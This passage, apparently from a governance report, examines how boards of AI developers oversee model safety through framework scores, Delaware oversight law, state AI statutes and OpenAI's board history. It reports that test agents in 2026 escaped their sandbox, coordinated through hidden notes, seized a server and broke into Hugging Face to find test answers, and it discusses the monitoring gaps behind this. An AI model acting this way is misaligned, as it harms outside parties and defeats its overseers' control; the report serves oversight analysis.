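Even an undisputed power over training would be harder to use than a power over releases. A release happens on a particular date, but training produces a series of intermediate versions, and employees may start using one while engineers are still improving it. Somebody has to decide which of these steps needs the directors' consent. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases about which models the rules cover, so the committee depends on employees to recognise when its consent is needed.

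### What twelve safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, who all worked at the AI risk organisation SaferAI at the time, offer the best comparison with the other signatories. They scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it ignores, 25% for a partial treatment, 75% for a detailed one, and 100% for an exemplary one. Phrases such as "we may consider" lower the score. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

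| Signatory | Whole framework | Risk governance | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 10% or less | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 10% |

Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for oversight by a board risk committee. The exceptions were Anthropic, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90%.

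Naver and OpenAI both scored 90%, but their boards have different powers. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, executives decide and directors can intervene. Naver also scored only 10% for structured risk reports to senior management and the board, so its directors make that decision with little guaranteed information. Anthropic had the opposite problem, scoring 75% for such reports but 25% for a board committee.

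The low scores for internal audit add to this difficulty, because most of these boards probably cannot count on reports from a team that answers to them. Outside reports may not make up for this, because none of the 12 companies promised to let external evaluators report their findings without interference.

A score based on documents measures what a company has promised, and practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company with a strong but unpublished committee charter would score badly. The criteria also cover only whether a process exists, so a committee that approved everything could still score well. OpenAI's 90% does not reflect the memorandum with California, because the researchers read only frameworks. SaferAI had also helped one of the 12 companies,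 the Emirati firm G42, write its framework, but G42 has not signed the Accord.

The scores are more useful for showing what companies could promise. A company that adopted the best governance provision found among the 12 would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap in any of the study's four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from established practice in other industries, whereas developers are still inventing some of the methods for analysing AI risk. A company can therefore give directors a right to see test results without waiting for a scientific advance.

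Some of the scores are already out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, replacing the one the study scored. OpenAI has added its governance framework and begun to rewrite the older one. Newer versions are not necessarily stronger, since the study found that some companies had weakened commitments in earlier revisions without clear justification.

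### Anthropic's board and trust

The study scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. That version made the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, responsible for decisions about dangerous capabilities. Staff sent them a Capability Report on what a model could do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. The two executives then shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of the directors.

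Anthropic was to send the trust a deployment decision before acting on it, together with the Safeguards Report and any internal and external comments. This gave the trustees some time to object, but no right to prevent the release. Anthropic also consulted them on changes to the policy, which puts the trust at the second step of the scale. The board had the right to approve the policy, though the study found no designated risk committee to examine individual models.

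This arrangement leaves decisions with the people who know most about the model, and executives can act in an emergency without waiting for part-time directors. The trustees' main remedy is to replace directors, which would probably take much longer than the few days or weeks before a launch. The trustees would therefore be more likely to influence the next release than the one that worried them.

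Anthropic's policy was clearer about who controls training than OpenAI's memorandum, because the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving relevant training decisions as well as deployments. The officer was an executive, however, and the study could not determine whether the role belonged to the first or the second of the three lines. Anthropic had also committed to an outside review about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its procedures. A director could use that review to check whether the Safeguards Report existed, but would need other evidence to judge whether the safeguards worked.

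By October 2026 Anthropic's board had a two-member safety and risk committee, which filled the most obvious gap behind the 25% score. Whether the committee can stop a release depends on what the board has delegated to it and on the third version of the policy.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

The other four signatories' frameworks cover executives and staff in much more detail than directors. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review its updates, but it does not specify whether they advise or oversee, and it does not name Alphabet's board. An Alphabet director therefore could not cite that phrase as giving her the right to see the safety tests of a new Gemini model.

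Meta scored 75% for setting out who decides on a release and by what criteria, and is as clear about this as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its framework mentions a leadership team that takes part in these decisions, but gives a board committee almost no role. Directors could use the framework to identify which executives to question, but they would have to rely on the board's general authority to get an answer.

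Nvidia's risk management teams have the authority to intervene in a project, and the company holds regular drills to test its emergency plans. But that authority belongs to employees. If a product manager persuaded a senior executive to overrule a team, nothing the study describes in Nvidia's framework would bring the dispute to a director.

xAI scored 0% for structured reports to senior management or the board, so its framework does not even secure the first power on the scale. It also scored only 10% for setting out how it decides whether to release a model. Its final framework, published in August 2025, dropped specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. Without thresholds, even a well-informed committee would find it hard to show that a model had broken the company's rules.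 Since SpaceX now owns xAI, the directors who need this information probably sit on SpaceX's board.

The four boards may still have these powers, because committee charters, proxy statements and registration statements can also grant them, and the study did not cover those documents. The Accord may also have changed the boards' powers since then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names no committee that any signatory has formed to meet the January 2027 target.

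A company could meet that target without creating a new committee. As listed companies, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia already need an independent audit committee, and any of the three boards could add AI safety to that committee's work. Its members would already be used to questioning auditors without executives in the room. But boards choose them largely for their financial knowledge, and the company's accounts already take up much of their time. The board would also have to spell out the committee's new powers, because its authority over the accounting firm does not automatically let it delay a model.

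The comparison below covers only what the memorandum and the published frameworks establish. For every company except OpenAI, it relies on Stelling and colleagues' descriptions of the frameworks.

| Developer | What directors or trustees may see | What they may order | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Briefings on major releases, and any reports the committee requires from executives. The chair also gets the company board's papers | The committee can withhold approval on safety matters, require safeguards and halt a release | Oversight covers development, with no express power to halt training or internal use |
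| Anthropic, under its May 2025 policy | Capability and Safeguards Reports. The trust sees deployment decisions before they take effect | The board approves the policy, and the trust advises on changes to it | An executive approves relevant training decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "governance bodies" review updates to the framework | No clear committee power | No clear committee power |
| Meta | No clear right for a committee | No clear committee power | No clear committee power |
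| xAI | No structured reports to the board | No clear committee power | No clear committee power |
| Nvidia | No clear right for a committee | No clear committee power, though risk teams can intervene | No clear committee power |

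## What the law requires of directors

A board that gives its safety committee none of these powers still has legal duties. Company law requires directors to oversee the company, and newer statutes require AI developers to assess their risks and report on them. Most of the signatories have been Delaware companies, so the most important company law comes from that state's courts, which require less of directors than many people would expect.

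### Two ways to breach the duty of oversight

The duty of oversight dates from a 1996 ruling about Caremark International, a healthcare company whose employees had paid doctors to refer patients to it. The company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the scheme. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, because he thought the case against them was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings them the information they need in time. Under an older ruling, directors could trust employees until something made them suspicious.

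In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard and set out two ways to breach it. Directors can completely fail to set up any system of reports or controls, or they can set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. AmSouth, the bank in that case, had paid $50 million in fines because employees broke the rules on reporting suspicious transactions. Its directors still won, partly because an outside auditor's report showed that they had approved policies, assigned staff to the work and relied on periodic reports.

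Bad faith matters because Delaware law lets a company waive its directors' liability for carelessness, even gross carelessness, and most companies do. They cannot waive liability for disloyalty, which courts have held includes bad-faith failures of oversight. Directors therefore usually owe no damages for misreading an audit report, but they may have to pay damages personally if they knowingly ignore it.

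### Blue Bell and Boeing

Blue Bell Creameries makes almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015, an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread from its plants and killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce, and a shareholder sued. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), an opinion by Chief Justice Strine, the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim against the directors proceed.

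According to the complaint, inspectors had reported dripping pipes and poor hygiene since 2009, and ten tests for listeria came back positive in 2014. Management received all of these findings. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for it on the agenda, and no rule requiring management to send it safety reports. Sanitation appears only once in the board's 2014 minutes, when an executive told the directors that a recent outside audit "went well".

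The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and had regular government inspections. Strine answered that this showed management nominally following some standard rules, but did not show that the board had an oversight system of its own. He asked only whether the directors had tried to create one, not whether it would have worked. A frontier developer could be in the same position if its engineers ran hundreds of safety tests and outsiders evaluated every model, but nobody had to tell the directors the results.

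Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out that Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty does not depend on a stock exchange listing.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to a much larger company in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the court held that shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, namely that the board had no way to oversee aircraft safety before the first crash and that it then ignored warnings until the second. Boeing's audit committee concentrated on financial risks. An AI developer that adds "model safety" to its audit committee's charter but never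 puts it on the agenda would run a similar legal risk.

The courts decided only that the allegations were strong enough for the cases to continue, not that the directors had done wrong. Both cases then settled, for $60 million at Blue Bell and $237.5 million at Boeing. Insurers paid the Boeing settlement, so even a successful claim may harm directors' reputations more than their finances.

*AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) says courts may extend directors' duty of oversight to AI, particularly where AI is central to a company's business. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides their models, so they resemble Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia have other large businesses, but so did Boeing, and a court still let an oversight claim about airplane safety proceed against its directors.

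### Why shareholders usually lose

The right to sue a director for harming the company belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to use it. To sue on the company's behalf, shareholders must show that at least half of the directors could not make that decision impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must support this with specific facts before they can question anyone under oath.

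In the Blue Bell case, the claim against two executives originally failed because the shareholder fell one director short of showing that a majority of the board could not impartially decide whether to sue them. The deciding director, W.J. Rankin, had worked for the family that ran the company for 28 years, and the family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. The lower court considered him independent because he had once voted against the chief executive on a governance matter. On appeal, Chief Justice Strine disagreed, because suing someone is a much more serious step than voting against him. A director of an AI developer who regularly argues with the chief executive might therefore still not count as independent when the board decides whether to sue that executive.

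Shareholders who clear this obstacle still have to show bad faith, and a modest amount of paperwork is usually enough to defeat them.

| Case | What the board had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) | Policies, responsible staff and periodic reports | Dismissed, despite $50 million in fines |
| General Motors (2015) | A system for reporting risks, which shareholders thought should have been better | Dismissed, although customers had died |
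| *City of Birmingham v. Good* (2017) | Reports on problems with coal ash ponds and on management's response | Dismissed |
| Blue Bell (2019) | No committee, schedule or required reports on food safety | Allowed to continue |
| Boeing (2021) | No means of overseeing aircraft safety | Allowed to continue |
| SolarWinds (2022) | One committee briefing on cybersecurity in about two years | Dismissed |

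The Accord's signatories aim to hold committee meetings by 31 January 2027. These meetings would probably satisfy the first half of the test even if the directors learned little from them. The law therefore gives directors a selfish reason to hold the meetings, but much less reason to make them useful.

### Breaking the law and taking a risk

SolarWinds sells software that helps organisations manage their computer networks. In 2020 it discovered that hackers, allegedly Russian, had hidden malicious code in its updates, which affected up to 18,000 customers. The company's shares lost almost 40% of their value. One of its passwords had been "solarwinds123". A committee of the board had heard one briefing on cybersecurity, in February 2019, and the full board had not discussed the subject between October 2018 and the attack.

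SolarWinds shareholders sued the company's directors over their oversight of cybersecurity and lost. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was "mission critical" for a company like SolarWinds, but he found no credible claim that the company had broken any binding law. The shareholders had cited guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission and a guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Glasscock held that the commission's guidance covered what companies disclose, not how they manage cyber risks, and that nobody had claimed the exchange's guide was binding.

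He also rejected the argument that the directors had ignored a warning. The February briefing, which he called an instance of oversight, described the danger but not an imminent attack. Other warnings, such as a security specialist's complaints in 2017, had never reached the board. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), a short order that adopted his reasons.

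Glasscock left open whether directors could ever be liable for failing to monitor an ordinary business risk, but noted that no Delaware court had yet imposed liability on that basis alone. He was more doubtful that they could be liable for a crime committed by outsiders. An earlier case over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott had failed partly because Marriott was the victim of an illegal act rather than its perpetrator.

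The distinction between harm caused by outside criminals and harm caused by the company itself is hard to apply to AI. If a criminal tricks a model into helping him make a pathogen, the developer can compare itself to SolarWinds. If the developer's own agent breaks into another company's network during a test, no outside criminal is involved, and the developer looks more like Boeing. However, computer crime laws usually require intent, and the courts have not settled whose intent counts when a model acts without instructions. Until they do, shareholders would have a stronger case if they could show that the company itself had clearly violated a statute.

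### An audit report as a warning

Directors who regularly receive audit reports can show that a reporting system exists. Delaware's corporate statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. But if a report contains a serious finding, the directors who received it can no longer claim that they did not know about it.

In the invented example of the 34 unrecorded agent sessions, suppose the full finding reaches the committee in November and an agent plants a flaw in the code in March. Shareholders would ask what the directors did in between. If the directors had heard both sides, accepted management's view that the severity was medium and recorded a January deadline, they would almost certainly not be liable, even though they were wrong. If the finding had appeared in three reports in a row and nobody had discussed it, a court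 might infer that they had consciously ignored it. The warning must also relate to the harm, so a finding about missing session records would do little to help shareholders suing over a failed pathogen filter.

The law therefore protects directors who respond to a problem, even if the response doesn't work. In the coal ash case, the directors had received reports on the problems and on what management was doing about them, and the court treated this as oversight. A committee that orders a repair, asks for a retest and follows up on missed deadlines does far more than Delaware law requires.

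The same rules give everyone involved a reason to prefer vague reports. If a report describes the 34 sessions as "some gaps in monitoring coverage, which management is addressing", the directors get a report but no clear warning, executives avoid an awkward meeting, and the auditor keeps a client. Delaware law discourages this only weakly. Directors who deliberately arrange not to hear bad news act in bad faith, but shareholders would have to prove that the vagueness was deliberate. Strine cites an earlier case in which executives hid the backdating of share options from the audit committee, and the court dismissed the claim against the directors.

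Executives face more pressure to pass on bad news than they used to. In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, and that they must report serious warnings upwards. An officer's duty is limited to his or her own area. An executive in charge of safety who leaves a failed test out of the board papers could therefore breach this duty. The employees who ran the test might not owe it, because they might not be officers.

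AI tools complicate the question of what directors know, because developers increasingly use models to monitor other models and summarise the findings. Bafus and colleagues argue that directors need not understand a tool's algorithm, but should know how the tool selects what to report and should act if it seems to be missing things. They suggest comparing its warnings with those of auditors and regulators. If an auditor found breaches that the company's AI monitor had not reported, the committee would learn of a possible fault in the monitor as well as of the breaches.

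### Minutes and shareholders' access to records

Shareholders usually build an oversight case from the company's own records, which Section 220 of Delaware's company statute lets them inspect for a proper purpose. The Blue Bell case depended on minutes that contained no discussion of listeria. Weil Gotshal (2021) advises directors to document their safety oversight in records that the company can give to shareholders on request, because a court may otherwise assume that the oversight did not happen.

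In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want in reasonable detail, and can normally obtain only a fixed list of formal documents. The list includes the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received in connection with an action they took, but not emails or messages. A court can order more in special cases.

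Shareholders could therefore obtain an audit report that the committee used in deciding on a release, but usually not one that stayed with management. If the directors received a report without deciding anything, the company could argue that it need not hand it over. Under the change, careful boards benefit more from keeping good minutes, but undocumented warnings are also harder to find.

Minutes and reports can also be used as evidence in other lawsuits. Someone injured by a model could demand them, and a sentence such as "the auditor rated this risk high" would help her case. Companies sometimes have lawyers commission an investigation to try to keep it confidential, but this protects legal advice, not the underlying facts. Bafus and colleagues warn that directors who upload board papers to an AI tool may create further copies that opponents can obtain, and that discussions with lawyers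 could lose their protection. They think an experienced person should decide what goes into the minutes. This is sensible advice for limiting lawsuits, but taken too far it would leave minutes without enough detail for a later committee to use.

### Could breaking the Accord be a breach?

The Accord is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself illegal. Under the reasoning in the SolarWinds case, it would probably carry even less legal weight than the stock exchange's guide, because no regulator backs it and it does not define standards. A developer that never forms a board committee would break its promise, but its directors would not be liable for that reason alone.

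Facebook, now Meta, agreed to a privacy order with the Federal Trade Commission in 2012. Unlike the Accord, the order had the force of law, and the company paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating the order. Shareholders then sued the directors, including Mark Zuckerberg, for letting this happen. The case reached trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day.

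The Accord could still matter indirectly. A chief executive who signs a public promise that directors will oversee model safety can hardly argue later that nobody thought safety was central to the business. Falsely claiming to comply with the Accord could mislead investors or customers, which other laws forbid. A company may also copy the promise into a document it must legally follow, such as the safety framework that California now requires the largest developers to publish and comply with. If that framework promised that a board committee would review every outside audit, skipping a review would violate state law, and shareholders would have the binding rule that the SolarWinds plaintiffs lacked.

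### Public benefit corporations and other states

Because Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, their directors must balance profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. This duty mainly protects directors who choose caution. If they delay a profitable model to fix its pathogen filter, shareholders will find it hard to argue that the directors should have put revenue first.

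Delaware's public benefit corporation statute adds little pressure on directors who are not cautious. It requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but it gives the public no right to sue. Shareholders who want to enforce this duty must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A court will also accept almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors choose. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty in safety decisions under its memorandum with California, which the Attorney General can enforce but injured members of the public cannot.

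The ordinary duty of oversight also exists to protect the company. Shareholders who sue over a breach recover money for the company, and only after it has been damaged. If directors ignored a finding and outsiders were harmed but the developer lost nothing, shareholders would have no case.

Companies can also choose another state's law. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has required shareholders of listed companies to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a similarly serious wrong to hold a director liable. It also lets those companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for anyone suing on their behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion, so only a few of the largest investors could sue. Nevada, another popular alternative, also requires intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing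 violation of law. A director at such a company is less likely to be held liable for ignoring an audit report.

### State laws on frontier AI

Statutes can require particular reports, audits or decisions, which the courts' test does not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant to boards. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use outside assessors, and how internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The framework must also cover how they review their assessments before releasing a model or using one extensively internally.

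SB 53 requires whistleblower reports to reach directors, though it does not require an independent audit. A large developer must give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The employee gets monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. If an engineer reports that her manager removed a failed test from an audit file, executives cannot lawfully keep her report from the board indefinitely. The directors would also find it hard to claim afterwards that they had received no warning.

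The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53's transparency rules, a small cost for companies of this size. Shareholder lawsuits may be the larger threat, because a violation gives shareholders a breach of law on which to base an oversight claim, with damages that depend on how much the company lost.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not require an independent audit either, so companies need not give their directors an audit report. Executives who ignore a finding from a voluntary audit face a penalty only if they also break one of the Act's rules,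 for example by misrepresenting what the company does.

Illinois goes further than other states by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315. Crowell & Moring single it out as the state whose new law includes safety audits. Until 2028, directors depend on the audits their companies choose to buy. Once audits are compulsory, a board that lets the company skip one is letting it break the law, not just accepting a business risk. A finding that the company has broken the statute would also be a much clearer warning to directors than a finding that its safeguards fall short of best practice. Directors should still make sure the auditor's contract guarantees them the full report.

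California has begun to regulate the auditors as well. Crowell & Moring report that laws signed in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors, and compare these laws with the Accord's promise of an external auditor. Two bills had proposed different ways to do this. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with the state and had the state take complaints about them.

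Validation would partly answer Desai's complaint that nobody has defined who may carry out an assessment. It would also help directors show that the company chose its expert with reasonable care. But it covers only the auditor's fitness, and directors could still ignore what an excellent auditor finds. The legal defence in the original SB 813 illustrates another danger. If a certificate helps a company win lawsuits, the company may look for the organisation most likely to grant it.

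### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show compliance. Its eighth commitment comes closer to describing a board's role than any of the American state laws. A company that signs the code must assign responsibility for overseeing these risks, managing them, and providing assurance that the process works.

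The code suggests that a risk or audit committee of the board handle oversight and that a chief audit executive, supported by internal audit, provide assurance. Gomez and colleagues explain that the results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but that the company can decide whether its own staff or outsiders do the checking. The code gives a developer with no internal audit function a stronger reason to create one than the Accord does. The Accord has the internal team report to the board committee but does not require that team to be independent of management.

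| Signatory of the Accord | Position on the European code in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed the whole code |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitment on boards |
| Meta | Refused to sign |
| Nvidia | Not on the first list of signatories |

A company that has not signed must still obey the AI Act if it sells such models in Europe, so Meta has to show that it manages the same risks in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $200 billion, 3% is $6 billion, several thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The company is fined, not its directors personally. A neglected audit finding is evidence that the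 company failed to manage risk, but the Commission would still have to find a breach of the Act.

### The federal bill

No federal statute yet requires a frontier developer's board to receive a safety audit. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress was still considering in late October 2026, would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. Because it is still a bill, directors face no penalty under it for ignoring an audit finding. An advisory committee has recommended that the federal markets regulator require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI. Investors would then learn which directors were responsible, but those directors would not have to read an audit.

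## What boards have done at AI developers so far

The law gives directors much freedom, so their past conduct is a better guide to board oversight than their legal duties. Almost all of the public record concerns OpenAI. Its board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within days. Its safety committee was already in place when the company's agents broke into another firm's systems in July 2026.

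### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on the board at the time, said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the directors beforehand and that they found out from Twitter. Her comments came out in the same week that OpenAI announced its new safety committee. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Both accounts can be true, because executives may have thought the launch too minor to mention before ChatGPT became the company's most important product. If management tells the board only about what it considers important, the board will not hear about developments that management underestimates.

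The directors also learned late about a test of GPT-4. Such tests needed approval from a joint safety board that OpenAI had with Microsoft, its largest investor. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Microsoft tested the unreleased model in India without that approval. OpenAI's directors heard about it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. According to Hagey, Altman also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three new features, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

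On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, left the board.

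Ilya Sutskever, another of the four and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. In October 2025, he testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to suppress it. But he also testified that much of his material came from one executive, Mira Murati, that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned, and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process.

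Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its authority but too quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety.

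The crisis was more relevant to safety oversight than this last finding suggests. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Either she is right and the directors could not have overseen safety, whatever their main reason for dismissing him, or she is wrong and they removed a chief executive on poor evidence. Regular reports from someone other than Altman would have helped in either case. The directors had learned about the launch from social media and about the India test by chance, so they had no file of dated findings to show the staff and could not explain their decision.

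The dismissal changed who ran OpenAI for less than a week, but its indirect effects may have been larger. The new board formed its safety committee six months later, as Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. OpenAI might have created one anyway as its models improved, though the crisis had made the company's governance a public issue.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

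In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents taking the test were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes a series of earlier warnings.

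| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplies software packages | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the server to reach the internet | Around this time, one team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network for ways in | Traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
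| 5 July | Had taken administrator control of the server by this date | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not connect the break-in with their own agents until 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The observation in late May came more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

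Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone told the directors about these events before 20 July. In early July, even the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. The committee could demand reports and require safeguards, but it could hardly have used these powers against a danger that senior security staff had not recognised.

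If the chair had heard about the compromised server on 5 July, he would have had six days before the break-in began. He might have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, and the team that noticed the notes in May might have spoken up. But the staff had removed the shared password and blocked the routes they knew about, so they would probably have told him they had fixed the problem. A part-time director would have needed unusually good reasons to disagree. It would also be easy to overload him with alerts, since most turn out to be harmless.

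The committee could more plausibly have made a difference months earlier, by asking which models the company monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to their computing cost. It believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

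An auditor can find a gap like this without predicting an attack, by listing the company's most capable models and checking which ones lack a monitor. If the auditor had reported those models, directors could have asked whether the computing power saved was worth the risk. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's committee ever raised the subject.

OpenAI is also writing a new procedure for misbehaving models. It will set severity levels, identify the teams that must respond, and clarify who may pause or restart work. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. None of the published steps requires anyone to tell the directors. Requiring staff to tell the committee's chair whenever an agent gains administrator access would fill this gap without sending him every alert.

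### What the committee did after the breach

The clearest evidence of the committee's involvement is a 21 July post by OpenAI (2026), published the day after the company linked its agents to the break-in. OpenAI had imposed strict controls on its research systems, which slowed its research, and wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on these controls and their impact. It also said its investigation was taking place "with oversight from" the committee. In an update a week later, it promised to go through the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

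The committee therefore knew about the breach soon after executives did and received repeated briefings. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the directors asked for any of the controls, or rejected or changed any proposals. "Oversight" of an investigation could mean choosing the investigators and questioning them in private, or only reading a draft. The technical report adds little. It describes staff reporting regularly to executive leadership during the response, and notes that the investigation and repairs went through the company's safety governance, including the committee.

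The directors could perhaps have widened the scope of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, wrote 91 pages about the incident, compared with OpenAI's 37. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the warnings of May, June and 5 July, and the company's response after the break-in.

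The narrow scope let METR and Redwood finish quickly, which was useful because other developers needed to know soon how the agents had cooperated. But the outsiders studied only the agents' behaviour during the week of the attack, and the account of what staff knew and ignored came from OpenAI itself. The staff's conduct matters at least as much to a board, because directors supervise the people who run the company. The committee could have asked for a wider investigation, and may have received one in private. OpenAI also used outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, and is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

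### Pausing work on Astra

Astra, a more capable OpenAI model, had played no part in the breach. OpenAI then announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security standards. Constantin notes in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

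The company reached its conclusion about Astra the night before the announcement, so directors could have had only hours to comment on the pause. Making staff wait for them would have been a mistake. A decision to restart is more suitable for a committee. OpenAI halted some frontier training for two weeks after the breach and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August, after setting new requirements, so directors had time to ask whether staff had met those requirements and who had checked.

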